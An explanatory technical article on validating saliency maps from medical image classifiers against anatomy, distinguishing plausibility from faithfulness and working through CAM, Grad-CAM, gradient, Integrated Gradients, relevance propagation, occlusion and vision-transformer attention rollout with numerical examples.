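# Validating saliency maps from image classifiers against known anatomy and ground truth

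## What a saliency map claims and what validating it would mean

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of internal numbers set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular scan scored high. The usual attempt to explain a score is a saliency map, which gives every point of the image a value meant to show how much that point matters to the classifier's output. Researchers in medical imaging often compare the strongest part of the map with the anatomy that doctors associate with the disease, and take a match as evidence that the classifier learned the right thing.

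A brain MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, each storing one brightness value. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used grids of 160 × 240 × 256, close to ten million voxels per scan. Heads differ in size and shape, so software first warps each scan until its structures line up with a standard template, a step called registration. The template in this study was MNI152, a widely used average brain. After registration, a given coordinate refers to roughly the same structure in everyone, and an atlas (a labelled map of the template) gives the structure's name.

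A convolutional neural network processes the scan in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. The last layers condense the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit, which a final formula turns into a probability. Many saliency maps are computed from either the gradient of the class score or the last set of feature maps. If S is the score for Alzheimer's disease and xᵢ is the brightness of voxel i, the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when that voxel alone gets slightly brighter. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest gradient map as the absolute value of this gradient at every voxel. A class activation map instead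 adds up the last feature maps, weighted by their importance for one class. Neither calculation uses knowledge of brains or disease.

*A deep learning MRI approach outperforms other biomarkers of prodromal Alzheimer's disease* describes a network trained and tested on 975 scans of patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 1,943 scans of healthy people. In the test set, the network scored a random patient's scan above a random healthy person's about 97% of the time. Its class activation map was strongest in the left medial temporal lobe, near the hippocampus, a small, deep structure that memory depends on. A neurologist would want the map to highlight this area because, according to *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, hippocampal volume is the best-established MRI marker of the disease.

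*AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured enrichment, the share of saliency inside a region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A uniform map would score 1. In correctly classified patients, enrichment was 1.74 in the hippocampus and 2.82 in the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that widen as the tissue around them shrinks.

### Three claims behind one picture

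People use a bright hippocampus to support three different claims:

1. **Plausibility.** The map agrees with what experts know of the anatomy. In the example that *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives, a plausible map for pneumonia highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it.
2. **Faithfulness.** The map agrees with what the classifier's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard: the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.
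3. **Relation to the disease.** The disease really does alter the marked region, either in patients generally or in the particular patient whose scan it is.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in language-processing systems and warned that many authors conflate the two, as they still do. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) treats saliency on the hippocampus, amygdala and neighbouring areas as evidence that the model's decisions rest on patterns consistent with the disease, and so infers what the decisions depend on from a match with anatomy. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) is more careful and denies that such maps establish clinical readiness, but still counts them towards the model's trustworthiness.

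It is easy to make a map that is plausible but not faithful. A program that ignored the classifier and pasted the atlas outline of the hippocampus onto every scan would produce maps that agreed perfectly with the textbook but showed nothing about the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about all scores based on such agreement: prior knowledge of anatomy is independent of the model, so agreement with it need not reveal anything about how the model works.

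Faithful maps can also look wrong. Tinauer and colleagues trained the same network on several versions of the same scans. Skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain, raised mean accuracy from 71% to 82%. When they then reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. The networks relied heavily on the contour of the brain, an edge that the preprocessing had itself sharpened. A faithful map of such a classifier has to mark that contour, and no textbook lists it as the site of Alzheimer's disease. (The contour does carry some information about shrinkage, so the networks were not exploiting pure noise.)

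A faithful map can mark features unrelated to the disease, or to whatever else the label names. Tinauer and colleagues recall a well-known classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. A faithful map of that classifier marks the watermark. The problem can be subtler in medical data, where a classifier can use a feature unrelated to the disease (a suppressor variable) merely to cancel noise in another feature. A map can also omit a feature that is related to the disease. In the black-and-white experiments, the patients' hippocampi were equally diseased at all three brightness thresholds, but hippocampal features entered the maps only at the highest. At the lowest threshold, the networks still classified 78% of the stripped scans correctly.

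In the clinic, a saliency map can highlight a plausible region for a disease that the patient doesn't have. Limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy, or LATE, is a separate disease from Alzheimer's, in which a different protein accumulates. *Disease progression in probable limbic‐predominant age‐related TDP‐43 encephalopathy* describes significant hippocampal atrophy in LATE, which also causes memory loss much like that of Alzheimer's. Groot, Calandri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Individuals Fulfilling Clinical Criteria for Limbic-Predominant Age-Related TDP-43 Encephalopathy*, applied the new diagnostic criteria to 3,606 memory-clinic patients and placed 8.2% of them in a LATE group, some with Alzheimer's disease as well. Forty had dementia and probable LATE, which requires a negative test for amyloid, the protein that marks Alzheimer's. The clinic had suspected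 Alzheimer's in 20 of those 40. If a classifier made the same mistake because the hippocampus was small, its map would be plausible and might be entirely faithful, but the patient would have another disease. The map would still show a region that Alzheimer's affects in general, but doctors usually care about the claim about the patient, which would be false.

*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) shows how much work it takes to keep the claims apart. The paper aims to verify that its model picks up genuine pathological signals. When the regions marked by its maps were masked, the predicted probability of disease fell faster, which is some evidence of faithfulness. The paper also cites earlier literature on those regions, which is evidence of plausibility. Both results could hold even if the signal is not pathology, since the model could be picking up an artefact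 of the scanner or the registration within the right region.

### Reading a mismatch, and reading a match

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* describes two patients whom the same network scored above 90% for Alzheimer's disease. In one patient, the map was strongest in the temporal lobe, and the marked areas included the hippocampus. In the other, it was strongest mainly in frontal areas. The researchers chose this pair because their maps were the most dissimilar among such patients, so the contrast is extreme, but anyone who validates maps will have to explain milder differences of the same kind. The frontal map could mean four things.

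The model's output for this patient may instead depend on frontal tissue, or on some irrelevant property of the scan in the same region.

Alternatively, the saliency method may be wrong, and the network did rely on the hippocampus. This is a real possibility, because *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods can produce contradictory maps of the same model.

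The reference may also be incomplete. This patient may have lost tissue in the frontal lobe, in which case the list of expected regions was too short. References also fail in more ordinary ways. Lepcha and colleagues note that the ventricles in their atlas are smaller than the enlarged ventricles of older participants, so some saliency inside a real ventricle is counted as outside it.

Finally, the scoring method may be at fault. The hippocampus is so small that even if average saliency is higher there than in the rest of the image, most of the total saliency will usually lie elsewhere. Such a map would fail on a score based on the hippocampus's raw share of total saliency, but not on one that adjusts for its size.

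*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) repeats an older warning that an unreasonable-looking explanation may reflect a fault in either the model or the explanation method. In practice, researchers can choose whichever reading they prefer. *Deep learning prediction of mild cognitive impairment conversion to Alzheimer's disease* describes a network that predicted which patients with mild memory problems would develop the disease. The network's maps did not uniformly highlight the hippocampus, and the authors suggested that the hippocampus might not yet have shrunk enough to be informative. That may well be true, but the other three explanations fit the same maps, and the comparison with anatomy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

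Matches deserve the same suspicion but rarely get it. A bright hippocampus may mean that the output depends on the hippocampus, but it may also come from a coarse map of ventricular enlargement that spills over from the adjacent horn of the lateral ventricle. The reference may also be so broad that almost any map would agree with it. The study of conversion just mentioned found earlier reports linking Alzheimer's disease to the cingulate gyrus, the middle occipital gyrus and the putamen, all of which its maps had marked. A score that does not account for size will also reward a map for covering a large region by accident. Errors can also cancel, as when a faulty method produces a map that matches known anatomy although the classifier relies on a shortcut.

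Comparing a saliency map with known anatomy tests the model and the saliency method at once. A researcher who already trusts the method can use a match to judge the model, and one who already knows what the model relies on can use it to judge the method. Most researchers are in neither position, and Siegel and colleagues point out that without a known answer, researchers cannot distinguish an incorrect map from a correct map of a model that uses a shortcut. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports a similar objection, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model's accuracy but not the explanation's faithfulness.

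Separate tests are feasible. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* compared its maps with the known pathology of dementia and separately measured how much the marked regions mattered to the prediction. Both analyses included a comparison with control maps, some of them from scrambled images, that should show no association with dementia. Such care is uncommon. Of the 75 neuroimaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 26 did not check their maps against biology at all, and 31 did so only qualitatively, often by noting that earlier papers had named the same regions. The other 18 compared them quantitatively.

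### What people want validated maps for

The validation a saliency map needs depends on its use. A developer debugging a model wants to catch it giving the right answer for the wrong reason, so only faithfulness matters. A faithful but implausible map is then the useful result, because it shows the model relying on something like a watermark or the edge left by skull-stripping. A method that tends to produce reassuring maps is worse than no method, because it can hide these errors.

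Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a radiologist reading a mammogram who would probably trust an AI's diagnosis of cancer on hearing that it rested on a patch of tissue that the radiologist also considers cancerous. That trust is reasonable if the map is faithful to the model and the patch is in fact a tumour. If the map is merely plausible, it matches the radiologist's opinion without providing the independent support that the radiologist takes it to provide. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) in effect calls this deception, because the user comes to believe in a rationale that the model does not follow. A more anatomical map also does not mean a better classifier. Of the seven models that Lepcha and colleagues compared, the one most focused on the hippocampal region staged the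 disease less accurately than their own, and the least focused ranked in the middle for accuracy.

Requiring a saliency map to be plausible can hinder the discovery of new biology. A researcher looking for unknown effects of a disease hopes for a bright spot that no textbook predicts, and discarding every such spot would discard the discovery too. Haufe and colleagues note that experts may reject a correct explanation because it rests on a pattern that nobody has yet recognised. To make a discovery, the researcher needs both a faithful map and independent evidence that the disease alters the region, which the classifier alone cannot provide.

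The work of validating a map falls into these steps:

1. Produce the map, from a convolutional network, a vision transformer or a linear classifier.
2. Choose the anatomical reference, and decide beforehand what a match could show.
3. Turn the top of the map into a score and compare it with chance.
4. Check that the map depends on the trained model.
5. Test the saliency method on tasks whose answer is known.
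6. Change the image to find out whether the classifier relies on the marked region.
7. Compare the map with radiologists' markings, and ask whether a match signals a correct prediction.

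## Producing class activation maps and gradient maps from a convolutional network

Researchers developed the common kinds of class activation and gradient maps between 2013 and 2017 and tried them mostly on photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Medical imaging studies in 2026 still use them with few changes.

### The class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for networks that end in two simple operations. Suppose the last convolutional layer produces K feature maps, each a grid of H by W cells, and let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of feature map k at row u and column v. The first operation, global average pooling, replaces each feature map by its mean Fₖ. The second, a linear layer, multiplies each mean by a learned weight wₖ and adds a constant b, the bias:

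z = b + Σₖ wₖFₖ, where Fₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

Here z is the class score, or logit. If wₖ is positive, the pattern that filter k responds to counts as evidence for the class, and if wₖ is negative, it counts against. The class activation map (CAM) applies the same weights at every cell, before any averaging:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Summing the map over all its cells and swapping the order of the two sums gives back the score:

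Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ · HW · Fₖ = HW(z − b)

Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their version has neither HW nor b, and the values in their map sum exactly to the class score.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude from this identity that the map distributes the class score across its cells and is not an independent measure of the decision. If a network wrongly gives a healthy person's radiograph a high score for pneumonia, the map must contain a large net amount of evidence for pneumonia. Taking that amount as confirmation would count the same evidence twice. The identity doesn't fix where the evidence lies, since shuffling the cells would leave the sum unchanged. Whether the location helps to spot wrong predictions therefore has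 to be tested, which they did on radiographs from three sites.

The weights given to feature maps matter as much as the maps' activity. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a photograph of a car in which the most active feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a picture of that feature map would have pointed to the wrong part of the car.

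CAMs take very little computation, because one forward pass (running the image through the network once) gives the maps for every class. However, the method restricted the network's design. Several popular networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of the grid through its own weight. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with pooling and a single linear layer, then retrained the networks. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

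### Grad-CAM and what it cuts away

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. They took each feature map's weight from the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature map, averaged over the grid:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v))

For a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM is the positive part of the CAM divided by HW, or L = max(0, M)/HW. Raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount δ raises the mean Fₖ by δ/HW and the score by wₖδ/HW. The gradient is therefore wₖ/HW at every cell, and so is its average. Chapagai and colleagues checked this result on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

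Grad-CAM is only an approximation for networks with other endings. Suppose the gradient for one feature map is +1 across the left half of the grid and −1 across the right half. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map no weight, although the score depends on it at every position. The sum identity also doesn't hold in general for these networks. Interpreting a Grad-CAM map therefore requires knowing how the network ends.

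A grid of two by two cells is enough to show what the cut at zero does. Let a semicolon separate the rows, and take two feature maps:

A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 2, 2], with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5

Filter 1 might respond to shrunken tissue and filter 2 to healthy tissue. Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so z − b = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The CAM is

M = [4, 0; −1, −1]

and its cells add up to 2, which equals 4 × 0.5, as the identity requires. Grad-CAM keeps only the 4 in the top left corner (divided by 4). The two bottom cells lowered the score, but they now look the same as the top right cell, which had no effect on it. The positive part alone adds up to 4, as if z − b were 1, twice its true value.

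If w₂ is −2 instead, the CAM becomes [4, 0; −4, −4] and z − b falls to −1. With a bias of zero, the prediction changes from disease to no disease, but the Grad-CAM map for disease stays the same, so the same bright spot can appear with either prediction. Evidence can also cancel out before negative values are set to zero. If one filter adds 3 and another subtracts 3 in the same cell, the CAM is zero there.

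Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative values because they wanted to find objects in photographs, where evidence against "cat" often comes from a dog elsewhere in the picture. Keeping the negative values raised the share of photographs in which the map failed to locate the object from 59.65% to 74.98%. The reason for discarding them is weaker in diagnosis, because healthy tissue is a valid reason for a low disease score, and a doctor may want to know where it is. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed that reversing the sign of the gradients produces a second map of the evidence against the class. In the first example, that map would be proportional to [0, 0; 1, 1].

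### Maps computed at the level of the image

The other common methods assign a value directly to each pixel or voxel, or to a small window around it. As before, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A backward pass computes gradients from the score back to the image and takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes.

| Map | Value at pixel i | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | size of ∂z/∂xᵢ | one forward and one backward pass |
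| SmoothGrad | mean of ∂z/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of the image | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the mean gradient between a baseline image x′ and x | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | share of z that reaches pixel i when each layer divides it among its inputs | one forward pass and one modified backward pass |
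| Occlusion | fall in z when a window over pixel i is covered | one forward pass per window position |

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes a saliency map from the gradient of a class score z with respect to each pixel value xᵢ. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradients ∂z/∂xᵢ. For colour images, the map uses the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels at each pixel. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can be low even if the pixel contributed heavily to the score.

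**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient at a single pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to notice, and found that it swung sharply although the predicted class stayed the same. They proposed averaging over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂z/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the image's brightness range and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. The method averages the maps from these copies rather than averaging neighbouring pixels, so it removes speckle without deliberately blurring the map.

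The early evidence for SmoothGrad was thin. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 photographs and conceded that the speckle might accurately describe the network. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the noise SmoothGrad adds also pushes some values outside the valid brightness range, which introduces new noise into the map. Brain scans are prone to this problem because skull-stripping often leaves the background at exactly zero. If zero is the lowest valid brightness, half the noisy background values fall outside the range. Siegel and colleagues nevertheless found SmoothGrad accurate on brain MRI tasks with a known answer.

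**Input times gradient** multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. In a linear model, z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the natural measure of a pixel's contribution is wᵢxᵢ, and this method extends that idea to a deep network. The maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image, because an edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero also disappear. If black is zero, the map can never mark a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

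That is a serious defect for brain MRI because fluid is nearly black on a T1-weighted scan, the standard anatomical type, so the ventricles will be faint in the map even if the network relies on their width. Some pipelines subtract the average brightness first, so zero means mid-grey and the map is faint in tissue of average brightness instead. The same classifier, adjusted to accept the shifted values, would produce a different map for the same patient.

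**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, began with a function that defeats the plain gradient. Let f(x) rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, although the output would be 0 without it. Their solution was to choose a baseline image x′, usually black, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

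IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the rise in f. In general, the values add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, so comparing the sum with this difference checks the calculation. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, a study of mammograms, Jaheen (2026) used between 64 and 512 steps, aiming for a sum within 5% of the correct total.

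More than one map can satisfy completeness for the same function, input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input. An older method from economics, which changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, attributes half to each. Both sets of attributions sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line from the baseline to the image also preserve completeness, though they may treat two interchangeable inputs differently.

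**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divided the classifier's score among the input pixels. Starting from the output, which holds the whole score, each unit passes its share, called relevance, back to the units that fed it, until the relevance reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the unit's total.

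Suppose a unit with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and −2.9, which total 0.1. The basic rule gives the inputs 3/0.1 = 30 and −2.9/0.1 = −29, which add up to 1 but are far too large. Bach and colleagues proposed two fixes. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the magnitude of the total. With ε = 1, the inputs receive about 2.7 and −2.6, and the constant absorbs about 91% of the relevance. The alpha-beta rule divides one portion, α, among the positive contributions and another, β, among the negative ones, where α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs receive 2 and −1. With α = β = 0.5, they receive 0.5 each, so the sign of the second input's relevance depends on the setting.

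Bach and colleagues defined the method by constraints and acknowledged that different algorithms with different results could satisfy them. Researchers also mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue slides, used the epsilon rule for the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. Readers therefore can't tell how a paper's maps were made if it reports only "relevance propagation".

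Sundararajan and colleagues object more fundamentally that two networks that give the same output for every possible image can receive different relevance maps. Someone studying a network's internal calculation might accept this, but it is a problem when comparing the maps with anatomy, because the match could improve or worsen without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability meant that the covered part had supported that class. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and it can also show evidence against a class, because covering that evidence raises the score. It is slow in three dimensions. Moving a cube 16 voxels wide in steps of 8 voxels through a scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels takes about 17,000 forward passes.

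Occlusion results depend on the window's size and what fills it. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Jaheen blurred a 12.5-mm window instead of painting it grey, and moved it in 6-mm steps. Selvaraju and colleagues also used occlusion as a reference for other maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They counted this as evidence of faithfulness because it was higher than for the older methods they compared, but the two kinds of map still differed greatly for the same network.

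### Choices that change the picture

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps located objects progressively worse as the researchers moved to earlier layers, which have finer grids but respond to local features such as edges. Zhou and colleagues instead got a finer grid by removing the last layers of a network called GoogLeNet, which enlarged its final grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells, and retraining it with an extra convolutional layer. The localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2% (both counted over the network's five best guesses).

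**Logit or probability.** For a network with a single output, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit, and its gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. Using the probability instead of the logit therefore rescales one patient's gradient map without changing its pattern. The scale matters when a researcher averages maps over patients. The factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the average mostly reflects patients the classifier was unsure about. Occlusion has a similar problem. Covering a region that lowers the logit from 8 to 5 reduces the probability by less than 0.01, while an equal drop from 1 to −2 reduces it by 0.61. Chapagai and colleagues and Jaheen both explained the logit rather than the probability.

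When a network has one output for disease and another for health, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. A region that raises both equally will be bright in the CAM for disease but have no effect on the prediction. Mapping the difference between the logits avoids this problem. Simonyan and colleagues preferred to use a single class's score rather than its probability for a related reason. When they generated images to represent a class, the procedure could raise the class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

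A map can show signed values, absolute values or only the positive values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by using absolute values, probably because an object can be darker or lighter than its background. In a brain scan, though, the sign is meaningful, and taking the absolute value discards it. A negative gradient at the edge of the hippocampus implies that darkening the voxel, as happens when fluid replaces tissue, would raise the disease score.

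Keeping only the positive values can change the shape of the marked region. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The rims of the lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones. Removing the negative values would leave only a ring for each lesion, which would lower a score based on overlap with the whole lesion.

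**Baseline image.** Integrated Gradients explains why the model's score for an image differs from its score for a baseline image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that with a black baseline, nearly black pixels never appear in the map, because the difference between each pixel and its baseline value, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is close to zero. The map would therefore again omit the ventricles, which are dark on a T1-weighted scan. Using an average healthy brain as the baseline would let them appear, but the map would then explain why the patient's score differs from that of the average brain, and it could also mark ordinary differences in anatomy. Uniform noise is another option. The same paper suggests that there may be no baseline that is both consistent for all images and close enough to real data, which would make the need for a baseline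 a basic flaw in the method.

**Smoothing and display.** A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile because the map could otherwise look almost entirely black. Jaheen smoothed each map by 1 mm before locating its peak, so that a single stray pixel was less likely to determine the location. Smoothing can move the peak, and a cap gives all the strongest pixels the same value.

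**Upsampling.** To lay a CAM over the image, software enlarges the grid, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages. For a 320-pixel radiograph, the network that Chapagai and colleagues used produces a final grid of 10 × 10 cells. Interpolation turns those 100 numbers into 102,400 pixel values without adding information. One active cell, 32 pixels wide, becomes a smooth spot up to 64 pixels wide. The interpolation formula produces the spot's curved outline, which can look as if it follows an organ.

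Because every layer mixes in neighbouring values, a cell in the last layer depends on an area of the image, its receptive field, that is much wider than the patch the cell covers after upsampling. The evidence behind a bright cell may therefore lie partly outside that patch.

### What the grid is too coarse to resolve

A full-size chest radiograph is typically about 35 by 43 cm, so each cell of a 10 × 10 grid covers roughly 3.5 by 4.3 cm. Radiologists call a spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 cm across, so every nodule is smaller than a cell, and a 1 cm nodule fills about 5% of one. A CAM can therefore place the evidence in the right part of the lung, but it can't show whether the evidence came from the nodule, a rib crossing it or a vessel beside it.

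The Grad-CAM cells in Jaheen's mammograms were much smaller, about 6 mm. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast, or roughly six or seven cells, which is enough to locate it but not to trace its outline. Calcifications are clusters of calcium specks, each often less than half a millimetre across, so a cell can at best show roughly where a cluster is. Jaheen found that the ratio of saliency inside the lesion to saliency in the rest of the breast was about 3.5 times lower for calcifications than for solid masses. Coarse cells can't fully explain this difference, because the estimate pooled Grad-CAM with occlusion and with Integrated Gradients, which assigns a value to every pixel.

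Class activation maps can be even coarser for brain scans. Many networks halve the width of the grid five times between the image and the last layer. A 3D network that does this would reduce a scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels to about 300 cells. If the voxels are 1 mm wide, each cell is a 32 mm cube with a volume of about 33 cm³, roughly ten times that of one hippocampus. The cell that contains the hippocampus may also contain the amygdala, the adjacent horn of the lateral ventricle and a good deal of temporal cortex, so a reader can easily mistake evidence from enlarged ventricles for evidence from the hippocampus.

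## Producing attention maps from a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between the tokens over several layers. In each layer, a set of weights determines how much information each token receives from every other token. An attention map shows some of these weights at the positions of the patches.

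Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches P pixels wide yields N = HW/P² patches. A common configuration uses 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, which makes 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid. An attention map is therefore about as coarse as a class activation map. On a full-size chest radiograph, each patch covers about 2.5 by 3 cm. Cubes 16 voxels wide would divide a brain scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels into 2,400 patches, and with 1 mm voxels each cube would be slightly larger in volume than one hippocampus.

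The network adds one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. After the last layer, the classifier reads only this token. Whatever in the image affects the score must have reached the class token through self-attention, the one operation that moves information between tokens. For each token i, self-attention computes three vectors from the token's current content: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

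Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of token j's value in the mixture oᵢ that token i receives, and each row of A sums to 1. The layer multiplies oᵢ by another learned matrix and adds the result to token i's existing vector, a step called the residual connection. A small network then processes each token separately. Every layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. ViT-Base, a standard size, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

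### From attention weights to a map

The simplest attention map is the class token's row of A in the last layer. The researcher drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in their grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Each head gives a different map, so the researcher must average the heads or choose one. Choosing after seeing the maps risks picking a head that matches the anatomy by chance. If each of 12 heads had an independent 5% chance of peaking in the hippocampus, at least one would do so 46% of the time.

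There is a deeper problem with the last layer. By then, the token at the position of patch 1 has absorbed information from other patches, so attention to that token isn't attention to the pixels of patch 1. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, raised this problem for language models and proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

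Âₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The map is the class token's row of R. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the product as a sum over paths. The strength of each path from an input patch to the class token is the product of the weights along it, and rollout adds up the strengths of all the paths.

A network with a class token, two patches and two layers shows what the multiplication changes. In layer 1, the attention rows, each in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2, are:

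- class token: (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
- patch 1: (0, 0.1, 0.9)
- patch 2: (0, 0, 1)

In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 1, so its attention row is (0, 1, 0), and a last-layer map assigns all the weight to patch 1. But in layer 1, 90% of the mixture that formed patch 1's token came from patch 2, so much of the information that the class token gets from patch 1's token originated in patch 2.

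After mixing with the identity matrix, the layer 1 rows of the class token and patch 1 become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.55, 0.45), and the class token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). Rollout takes half of each layer 1 row:

0.5 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0, 0.55, 0.45) = (0.3, 0.425, 0.275)

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the layers without the residual connection | 0.1 | 0.9 |
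| Rollout with half residual weight | 0.425 | 0.275 |

Which patch is brighter depends on the residual weight. If the weight were below about 0.36 instead of 0.5, patch 2 would be brighter. The value of 0.5 comes from treating the old content and the attention mixture as equally large, but in a trained network their sizes vary with the layer and the token.

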